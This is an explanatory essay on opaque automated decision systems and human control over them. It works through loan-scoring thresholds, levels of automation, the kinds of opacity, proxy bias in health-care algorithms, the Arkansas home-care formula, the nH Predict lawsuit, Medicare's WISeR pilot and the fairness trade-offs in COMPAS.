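# Opaque algorithmic decisions and the handover of control to AI systems

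## What is handed over, and what makes a decision system opaque

An automated decision system is software whose output decides a case, operates equipment, or strongly influences a person's decision. Lenders use such systems to accept or refuse borrowers, welfare agencies to pick out claims for investigation, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and grid operators to relieve overloaded power lines. Some are conventional software, in which programmers write every rule. Others contain a learned model, a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit many past cases.

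A handover occurs when a decision passes from people to such a system, whether an organisation announces the change or lets it happen through habit. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) similarly defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a human used to carry out. That definition leaves out the common case of software making decisions that nobody made before, such as scoring every welfare recipient in a city for fraud, which no office had the staff to do. Some critics worry about the person affected by a decision, who may never learn why a claim failed. Others worry about gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that humans lose influence over society through many incremental handovers to AI, without any sudden takeover.

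### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank to lend her 10,000 euros. The bank's software collects her application form, her credit bureau record and two years of account transactions, and turns them into numbers for income, outstanding debt, missed payments and months in her current job. There is usually no field for the reason she missed a payment, such as a hospital stay, so that information is lost at this step.

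A model then converts the numbers into a score. In a simple scorecard, each item earns a fixed number of points, which a clerk could add up by hand. A large learned model uses thousands or millions of internal numbers to combine the items in ways that nobody chose individually. For both kinds of model, the developers had to pick a proxy target, which is a measurable stand-in for what the bank wants to know. Here, that is whether lending to her is sound, but the bank has records only of whether past borrowers fell, for instance, 90 days behind within two years, so the model predicts that instead.

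Say the score comes out at 0.12, an estimated 12 per cent chance of default. The score settles nothing until the bank sets a threshold, the level above which the system refuses, and the threshold follows from money. If the bank earns 1,000 euros on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, then lending pays when

(1 − p) × 1,000 > p × 9,000,

where p is the chance of default. That holds only when p is below 0.10. At 0.12 the bank expects to lose 200 euros, and the software sends a refusal. Yet if the score is accurate, 88 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid. The refusal reflects the bank's costs as much as anything about her.

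People can be involved at several points in this process. Developers and managers choose the data, the proxy target and the threshold once for all applicants. An underwriter may review every case, or only those with scores in a middle band, while the software decides the rest alone. A complaints officer may reopen a refusal. Even if a bank cites the underwriter as its safeguard, a manager who moves the threshold from 0.10 to 0.13 can change more outcomes in a morning than an underwriter does in a year.

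A loan decision grants or denies an opportunity, as do decisions about jobs and university places. In these cases the institution learns outcomes only for the people it accepted, so a bank's statistics don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. A risk assessment, such as a fraud score or a forecast of reoffending, concerns someone already known to the institution. It usually leads to an inspection, a detention or a treatment, which may itself change the predicted outcome. Allocating resources means ranking people against one another for a fixed supply, such as donor organs or nurse visits. The cut-off falls where the supply runs out, so a mistake in one patient's favour displaces another patient. Real systems mix these types of decision. A bank's decision to grant a loan includes a risk assessment, and its errors affect different people depending on whether one looks at the opportunity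 or the risk.

### From advice to control

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels of automation, which a presentation on satellite ground systems, GSAW (2020), restates in plain words. Here are the ten levels applied to the loan office.

| Level | Division of work | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | An officer reads the file and decides |
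| 2 | The computer offers options | The screen lists possible loan sizes and rates |
| 3 | The computer offers options and suggests one | The screen highlights "refuse" |
| 4 | The computer selects an action; the person performs it or declines to | The screen shows a draft refusal; the officer sends it or not |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The officer clicks, and the software sends the letter |
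| 6 | The computer acts unless the person stops it in time | The letter leaves at five o'clock unless the officer intervenes |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | The officer receives a daily list of refusals |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person on request | The officer can look refusals up |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it | The officer hears of a few unusual cases |
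| 10 | The computer acts without any human part | No officer sees the file |

A single number leaves out a good deal about how a decision is automated, because software may gather and combine the information fully automatically while a person still makes the choice. The officer at level 1 may be reading a file that a program assembled. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) therefore separate gathering information, integrating it, selecting a decision and implementing it. Operators of power grids, railways and air traffic helped to develop their framework, which describes three modes of working. In the first, the AI informs and perhaps recommends while a human carries out every action. In the second, both observe, decide and act side by side. In the third, the AI runs whole functions alone while an operator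 directs them. Even full AI control needs a fallback under this framework, so that the operator can take over at a lower level of automation after a fault. The researchers add that no single division of tasks suits every setting.

Levels 3 to 5 formally leave the final decision to a person. But if a loan officer accepts every recommendation, her review changes no outcome, and the people who built the model and set the threshold have in effect decided every case. Even a conscientious officer might do this. She may have four minutes per file and no information beyond what the model already used. Agreeing takes a click, while disagreeing takes a written justification, and she is blamed if a loan she granted against the advice goes bad. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it failed to flag, also makes her more likely to agree.

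To judge whether an officer is deciding anything, we need to know which of the system's recommendations she overrides, that is, replaces with a different decision. A good system should need few overrides, so the count alone does not settle the question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the officer overrides 20. If all 20 are among the wrong ones, she has removed two fifths of the errors. If she overrides one of the 50 wrong recommendations and 19 of the 950 sound ones, she has overridden 2 per cent of each group. She cannot tell bad advice from good, and the number of errors has risen from 50 to 68.

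Designers can discourage passive acceptance. GridOptions, a decision-support tool in a power grid control room, shows the operator several plans for relieving congested lines, with the evidence for and against each, so the operator has to compare the plans. The tool remains in a mode where humans take every action, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues want proof that it is reliable before anyone tries a more advanced mode.

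### What makes a system opaque, and to whom

A system is opaque to a particular person, whether user, subject, regulator or developer, when that person cannot find out why it produced an output. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same loan model can be opaque to the applicant and clear to the bank. He also ties opacity to justification. Someone who asks why a bank refused her a credit card wants to know the reasons and whether they were legitimate, not only the chain of causes inside the computer.

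In a widely cited 2016 article, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: organisations keep their methods secret, most people lack the expertise to read code or statistics even when they can get hold of them, and learned models use so much data and so many internal numbers that even experts cannot follow them. Secrecy can make a system opaque even when it uses no learned model. New York City matches pupils to schools by priority rules and random numbers, and Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, report that officials withhold the process from parents, citing trade secrets and the fear that families would exploit it.

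Scale limits experts' understanding of some systems more than others. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish systems that are opaque in practice from those that are opaque in principle. A competent engineer might understand any given part of a model but be unable to work through all its connections, especially if the developer retrains it every few weeks and each new version makes the last review obsolete. A system is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it, for example because the inner layers of a network correspond to nothing a person can identify. Wood and Rebera put virtually all models built from large datasets in both groups. They exempt some small learned models and systems built from explicit symbolic rules, which are generally transparent.

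Müller divides opacity differently, into three kinds. Shallow opacity is a matter of power, since the bank could explain its refusal to the applicant but does not. Standard or "black box" opacity extends to the experts. Anyone with access can see the system's inputs and outputs, but nobody can see or follow its workings. Deep opacity concerns what a body of data might reveal in future, under methods not yet invented or in combination with other records, and is unrelated to the number of layers in a network. The woman who lets the bank read her transactions cannot give fully informed consent, because no expert could list everything those transactions might disclose about her. Müller says deep opacity cannot be removed, but he qualifies this in his closing pages, since adding calibrated random noise to data or to query results can limit what anyone could ever learn about one individual. This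 remedy suits an epidemiologist studying populations but is of little use to a bank that has to decide about a particular person.

Opacity can also build up between organisations. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes the opacity of an algorithm, which makes it hard for developers to find defects, from the opacity of a process, which prevents outsiders from telling one step from the next. Its example builds on SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to detect welfare fraud, tax evasion and breaches of labour rules. Other agencies could receive its risk reports. In the paper's scenario, a later agency receives only the words "high risk", without the underlying data, the model or its error rate. Similarly, someone who sees only "high risk" on the loan applicant's file cannot know that the label stands for a 12 per cent chance of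 default, or that another lender would have set a different threshold. If a second system draws on similar data and reaches the same verdict, officials may mistake that for independent confirmation. The full cascade is hypothetical, but a single transfer between two offices is enough for the context to be lost.

### Whose interests opacity serves

Cofone and Strandburg ask why people choose to keep decision systems secret. They treat this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), knows more than the principal does, and has interests of its own. In their account, the public is the principal, and the agents are those who design, buy or run the systems. This is a familiar way to think about government agencies. They extend it to private lenders by arguing that anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give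 firms duties to the public, which make them its agents for those purposes. Readers who regard lending as a purely private bargain will resist this step, and much of the argument depends on it.

Interests diverge first over design. An agent may spend too little on accuracy when outsiders cannot tell how much better the system could have been, or may concentrate on errors that attract blame. A released defendant who reoffends makes the news, while one whom a court detains needlessly does not. The loan figures show how this works even without bad intent. The bank's sum contained its own gain of 1,000 and its own loss of 9,000. Suppose a sound borrower also gains 2,000 euros from having the loan. Counting that gain, lending is worthwhile whenever (1 − p) × 3,000 exceeds p × 9,000, so the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and our applicant gets her money. (Default can hurt borrowers as well,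 which would pull the threshold back down. The bank's sum leaves that out too.)

These incentives remain under automation, but the discretion moves to whoever designs or procures the system. Amazon built a tool to screen CVs, partly to make hiring more neutral, and trained it on its own past hiring data, which favoured men. One biased design decision by developers replaced many separate biased decisions by managers.

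Interests diverge again over disclosure, because the agent bears the liability, embarrassment and lost discretion while the public gets most of the benefit. Cofone and Strandburg therefore advise against taking the usual excuses for secrecy at face value. The fear that people will game the system is justified only if four conditions all hold: the system measures its real aim loosely, people can change the disclosed characteristic, they can do so with little effort or expense, and the change improves their score without making them more deserving. An applicant who pays off a credit card because doing so raises their score has become a better risk, so this isn't cheating. Nobody outside can game the choice of proxy target or training data. The law tolerates trade secrets partly because rivals can usually take a product apart and learn from it, but no competitor can assemble a lender's decisions,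 which are scattered among thousands of applicants. And when a government commissions a custom system, it has already paid for the invention through the contract.

That leaves technical inscrutability, which Cofone and Strandburg call exaggerated as a barrier to disclosure. They and Wood and Rebera are mostly talking about different things, so their positions conflict less than they appear to. Someone who can't follow a network's arithmetic can still publish what it predicts, what data went into it and how often it errs. Cofone and Strandburg add that the decision-maker picked the model, and that a more explainable one often performs nearly as well.

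Their argument shows a motive for secrecy, but not how often anyone acts on it. They would require disclosure when errors are lopsided, though an ordinary cost calculation like the bank's can also produce lopsided errors. They allow for this by letting the decision-maker rebut the presumption, as long as it explains the pattern openly.

### What control requires

To control a decision, a person must know that it was made, be able to judge it, and be able to change it in time. Each of these conditions can fail separately. A customer whom the software never shows a cheap loan does not know that a decision was made. A customer who is refused without a reason knows about the decision but cannot judge it. A customer who wins an appeal after the seller has sold the house to another buyer could judge the decision but could not change it in time. The same conditions apply to staff. At level 7, the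 officer learns of every refusal, but only after the letters have gone out.

Engineers speak of a human in the loop, who must give approval before the system proceeds, and a human on the loop, who supervises the system while it runs and may step in. Wood and Rebera point out that neither arrangement guarantees that the person can intervene. The person may not understand the system or see all its steps, and no one is fast enough to interrupt high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders in fractions of a second.

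Judging a decision does not always require understanding the model, though. In one of their examples, security staff use an opaque system that flags an unarmed man as a threat. An officer reviews the video, sees no weapon, and takes no further action. The officer still does not understand the model, but has independent evidence and time to use it. Neither would be available if the same model were in an autonomous weapon beyond radio range. The loan officer's position is between these two. She has time, but she cannot check a forecast of default over the next three years against the facts when she has to decide. She has to rely on the quality of the reasons and the data, so opacity is more damaging to her than to the officer with the video.

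### The objection that people are black boxes too

Objecting to opaque algorithms may seem to ask more of machines than of people. Thomson, van Stein and van den Berg (2023) observe in *The Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* that human decision-making is not entirely transparent either, and suggest that opacity may be intrinsic to intelligent decisions. Two loan officers can disagree about the same file, one officer can decide it differently a week later, and the reasons either gives may be afterthoughts. *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues similarly that bureaucracies and markets struck people as artificial and alienating when they were new, and that the feeling passed. That is a fair answer to unease about novelty, but a weaker one to a refused applicant, who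 still has nowhere to take her case however familiar the software becomes.

The usual reply accepts that institutions have always been opaque. In *Rational Opacity*, a May 2026 article from the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala grants this and says that AI replaces one form of opacity with another. He argues that the new form is worse because people can question and appeal a flawed human judgement, while a biased algorithm makes millions of decisions a day, too many for any such process to handle. The argument is stronger when institutions use the same model. If three lenders each wrongly refuse a fifth of sound applicants and their officers err independently, all three will refuse fewer than one sound applicant in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If they all buy the same model with that error rate, all three will refuse one in five, and applying to another of them won't help.

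A model's uniformity also makes it easier to test. An investigator can submit the same application twice with one detail altered and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with an officer who remembers the first file. Marwala gives no evidence on how often appeals against human officials succeed, and for a poor claimant facing a busy agency, appealing may be of little practical use too. The comparison between humans and machines therefore has to be made system by system, based on the appeal routes and testing that actually exist.

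Müller acknowledges the charge of a double standard but partly answers it by asking for an explanation from the people who use an AI system, rather than expecting the system to account for its reasoning as a responsible person would. He expects these people to be able to justify what they did with its output, to a standard that rises with the stakes, as it already does for judges and for engineers in safety-critical work.

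## Healthcare scores that predict the wrong thing

Like the bank in the loan example, hospitals and health insurers rely on proxy targets. They want to know who needs care, but their models predict a patient's spending or the length of a nursing-home stay. A model can predict its proxy accurately and still direct care to the wrong people. The usual accuracy tests don't reveal this problem because they compare the model's predictions with the proxy.

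### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are few, so health systems buy software that scores every patient. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which its developers had trained to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year from the past year's insurance claims. Race was not an input. The study took place at a large academic hospital, which automatically put forward patients scoring in the top 3 per cent and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

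The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They compared the number of chronic conditions among patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average, about 26 per cent more than the 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same score.

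Yet *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits the case and points out that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The gap came from using cost as the target. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, largely because they had less access to care. The model correctly forecast their lower spending, and the hospital treated the forecast as a sign of better health.

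Two invented patients show how this happens. Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Ann lives near a clinic and her treatment cost $12,000 last year. Beth works shifts, lives an hour from the nearest specialist and often goes without, so hers cost $7,000. Suppose the model is

predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.5 × last year's cost + $1,000 × number of conditions.

The model predicts that Ann's care will cost $11,000 next year and Beth's will cost $8,500. If the programme takes everyone above $10,000, Ann gets a nurse and Beth does not. Even if both predictions turn out to be exactly right, the model has ranked two equally ill women far apart. With the same past spending, Beth would need two more chronic conditions to qualify. This is why patients like Beth are sicker than patients like Ann with the same score.

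Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would select automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. That widely quoted rise is an ideal outcome, and changing what the algorithm predicted achieved less. When the researchers trained their own models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top-scoring group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7 per cent if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, they then tried a target that combined illness with cost, which removed 84 per cent of the bias as they measured it. The doctors who could enrol patients on their own judgement had corrected only a small part of the bias.

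The study covers one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the 2026 article *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses the study's warning that other installations may differ. The replacement target, a count of chronic conditions, includes only diagnosed conditions, so it can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. It is a better proxy than cost, but it errs in the same direction. The sickest patients are also not always those whom an extra nurse would help most, and benefit is harder to measure than either illness or cost.

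*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper that reworks the same case, shows that adding an input can make decisions worse when the target is a flawed proxy. This happens if, with the other inputs held fixed, the added one moves the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Easy access to a doctor could do this, because it raises spending and, if anything, lowers illness. A developer who included it would see the cost forecasts improve while the ranking by need got worse. The harm in this case began when someone decided what to predict, before any of the competing statistical measures of fairness between groups could apply.

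### A home-care formula that officials could not explain

The software Arkansas used to allocate home care did not use machine learning. The state's ARChoices programme is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, and pays aides to help disabled and frail older people wash, dress and eat at home. Until the end of 2015, a nurse assessed each person and set their weekly hours of care at her own discretion. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials approved a redesigned programme on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, and the state introduced one in January 2016.

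Under the new system, a nurse still visited, but only to complete a long questionnaire. The software used about 60 of the answers to sort the person into one of roughly two dozen categories, each with a fixed number of hours of care per week. The method, called Resource Utilization Groups, classifies people by the amount of care that others like them typically use. The state made the typical amount for a category the limit for everyone in it. If one category provides 37 hours and the next provides 28, changing a single answer can reduce someone's care by nine hours a week.

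The formula cut hours for 47 per cent of participants, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). One was Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia who ate through a feeding tube. Her care fell from 46 to 35 hours a week. Around 100 people came to the lawyers within a year. Most had received at least 40 hours and lost between 20 and 60 per cent of them. People who seek a lawyer have probably suffered unusually deep cuts, so their losses can't be taken as typical. The state could have supplied the full distribution but, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* fact sheet, had released no data on which kinds of people gained or lost hours.

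The same fact sheet reports that the formula was 16 pages long and that the director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it. Anyone with patience and the right documents could have worked through it by hand. It was opaque because of how the state had organised the decision. Specialists elsewhere had designed the method, a vendor had programmed it, and the officials responsible for the results had learned to operate it but not how it worked, so recipients had nobody to ask why their hours had fallen.

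This also meant that mistakes in the program could go unnoticed. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reported two that the litigation uncovered. The vendor had installed a version of the formula that failed to account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. An official who understood the formula could have found either mistake by working out one affected person's result on paper from their answers.

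The courts stopped the formula without ruling on whether it was accurate. In 2016 a federal judge held that the state had not given recipients adequate notice of how it now determined their hours. Seven recipients then sued in state court, and in May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula because it had given the public too little notice before applying it to about 8,000 people (Associated Press, 2018). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal official's email saying that the state could not let nurses use discretion to allocate hours instead. His concern was reasonable, since two nurses may give the same person different amounts of care. The state moved to a simpler algorithm. A simpler formula is easier to check, but its cut-offs can still be wrong. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers, says that 30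 per cent of participants were ineligible for any care under the new one.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

Patients too weak to go home from hospital often spend some weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. For many older Americans, a Medicare Advantage plan pays for the stay. Through these plans, private companies provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. UnitedHealth, a large insurer in this market, manages such stays through its subsidiary naviHealth, which uses a program called nH Predict.

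Both sides agree on much of what the program does. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a planning tool whose estimates include how long a patient will stay, how much function she will regain and where similar patients went afterwards. Past length of stay is again a proxy, because it reflects how ill people were but also whether they had family at home and when their insurers stopped paying.

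The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to decide when to end coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, also cites press reports of internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If employees did work to such a target, the program's forecasts would have looked accurate partly because employees made stays match them.

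UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says that care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve a stay but may not refuse one, and that doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the program. The company acknowledges that coordinators use the program to help choose when to review a patient's continued stay, but says they make the final choice of date.

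The timing of reviews can matter even if doctors make every refusal. Suppose each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending care that a patient still needs, and that these errors are independent. Over three weeks, a patient with three reviews would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal (1 − 0.95³), and a patient with seven would have a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁷). No public evidence shows how often nH Predict led to earlier or more frequent reviews. The example shows only that a program can influence refusals without making any, so the company's account and part of the plaintiffs' complaint could both be true.

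A US Senate investigation, separate from the lawsuit, found in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company brought in new staff, new procedures and a new program together, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the increase was due to the program.

### What the "90% error rate" measures

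Potter explains that the 90 per cent error rate often attributed to nH Predict in news reports and social media posts comes from the complaint. The complaint alleges that about 90 per cent of appealed refusals were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, 180 of them successful. Nobody has re-examined the other 99,800 refusals, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 per cent, if all were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because the patients who appeal are not a random sample. A patient is more likely to appeal if she has a strong case, a doctor who will write letters or a relative with time to make phone calls. Strong cases push the reversal rate above the true error rate. But very ill patients, and those with nobody to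 help them, may be both less able to appeal and more likely to have needed the care, so many wrong refusals could have gone unchallenged.

The figure also doesn't measure the program's accuracy. nH Predict forecasts a number of days, so its error rate would measure how far those forecasts fell from the patients' actual needs. A reversed refusal is a failure of the whole process, including the doctor who signed it, unless the reversal came about because the patient sent in records that the first reviewer never saw.

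The pattern extends beyond one company. Potter reports that in 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization, the insurer's approval in advance of treatment. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed at least 9.6 per cent of all their refusals, or more than 300,000. This figure is firmer than the 90 per cent and still serious, although it includes refusals made without algorithms.

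### The lawsuit and the federal rule

The courts have not yet decided whether nH Predict denied anybody care. In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides the state laws behind them, but it let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth told customers in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court can consider whether the company kept that promise. According to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025), a law firm's summary, the judge also excused the plaintiffs from first exhausting Medicare's appeals process.

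In March 2026, the court's *Order* (2026) on the exchange of evidence granted much of what the plaintiffs wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over records from its internal AI review board and documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company may withhold the program's source code, data and rules, which the magistrate judge did not consider relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what the company intended the program to do but be unable to test it.

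The plaintiffs say they overpaid for their insurance and would have paid less had they known how the company handled claims. In September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court has since asked the parties to propose later dates. A list of filings kept by Georgetown Law shows no ruling on the merits or on the class up to 18 September 2026.

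Federal rules address algorithms in Medicare Advantage, but this lawsuit will not enforce them because the judge confined it to the terms of the policies. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, issued a regulation in April 2023 that applied from 2024. It requires a plan to decide whether care is medically necessary from the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional must review a refusal on medical grounds before the plan issues it. Under CMS guidance from February 2024, a plan may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it cannot end her care based on the prediction alone. The plan must first reassess her condition, and it remains responsible for ensuring that the software complies with the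 coverage rules.

The rule covers only the grounds for a refusal, so the plan can still use a prediction to set the date of the next review. The rule is also hard to enforce from outside, because a physician who reads the file and reaches her own view writes much the same letter as one who has seen the predicted discharge date and agrees with it.

### WISeR and payment by the refusal

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, had rarely required approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a trial of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers 41 types of service that CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Private technology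 companies review the requests for approval, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the companies receive a percentage of the savings from requests that do not end in a paid claim, while the contractors that normally process Medicare claims recover only the cost of their reviews. CMS wants to eliminate waste and uses unpaid claims as a measurable substitute, so a company earns the same fee whether the unpaid claim was for a useless injection or a necessary one. Because this proxy is written into the contract, it would influence the companies even if their software were perfect.

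As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review every refusal, withholds part of the pay of contractors with poor quality scores, and denies a contractor its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The last safeguard works only if patients appeal. If they appealed at the 2023 Medicare Advantage rates, contractors would keep their fee on about 90 of every 100 refusals. Human review prevents software from refusing a request alone, but the clinician reviews on behalf of a company that earns more when it refuses. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to these companies, and that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress before it took effect.

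The first months went badly. Hanson draws on letters that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. In February the agency told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for a first decision was three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters at all. In March CMS questioned the Washington contractor's pattern of refusals. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had since fixed the main problems. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the foundation's records include reports of harm to patients, but the letters Hanson describes do not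 establish that anyone lost care they needed.

A JAMA study by researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota measured the pilot's effect on treatment by comparing its six states with the rest of the country, using health records from 2024 to mid-2026 (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Patients in the pilot states received 15 per cent fewer steroid injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20 per cent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that services outside the programme showed no significant change, so a general slump in treatment is an unlikely explanation. He also notes that the data were not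 restricted to Medicare patients, so the drop among people subject to the rule may have been larger.

These figures show the effect of the whole programme, including its paperwork, its delays and the requests that doctors decided not to make. A review office without any AI might have produced a similar drop. Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. To find out, someone would have to track the health of the patients who went without it. Congress may act before that happens. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, and the stopgap law that keeps the programme funded expires on 11 December 2026.

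## Who bears the errors in credit, welfare and hiring

A hospital that predicts spending instead of illness is predicting the wrong thing. A bank that predicts default is closer to what it cares about, but it will still refuse some people who would have repaid, and they may come disproportionately from one group. Whether the bank spreads its errors fairly depends on how they are measured, and the usual measures often cannot all be equal across groups.

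### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a bank refuses every applicant whom its model flags as a likely defaulter. The model's scores are calibrated if they match default rates in every group, so that, for example, 12 per cent of the applicants scored at 0.12 in each group would default. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged applicants who would default. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who would repay but are flagged, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom the model misses. A manager who wants refusals to be justified will look at precision, but an applicant who would repay has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

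The last three measures are tied together by the base rate, here the share of a group who would default. Take N applicants with a base rate of p. The model catches pN × (1 − FNR) of the defaulters. For every defaulter it flags, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV sound borrowers. Multiplying these gives the number of sound borrowers refused, and dividing by the number of sound borrowers in the group, (1 − p)N, gives

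FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose the model has a precision of 60 per cent and a false negative rate of 40 per cent in two groups of 1,000 applicants with different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| Defaulters refused | 300 | 120 |
| Sound borrowers refused | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
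| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

A refusal is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a sound borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B. If a wrongful refusal costs a borrower 900 euros because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, the average cost per sound borrower is 360 euros in group A and 90 in group B. She cannot discover this difference from her own case, because a false positive rate describes a whole group and only the bank holds the other applicants' records.

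### COMPAS and the impossibility results

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's score for estimating whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe answered that the ratings were equally precise for both races, and other researchers found the score calibrated.

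In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both sides' figures. She also derived the formula above and showed that the two findings were linked. In this data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended, which raises the last term in the formula. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the high-risk cut-off too low, but a large gap remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

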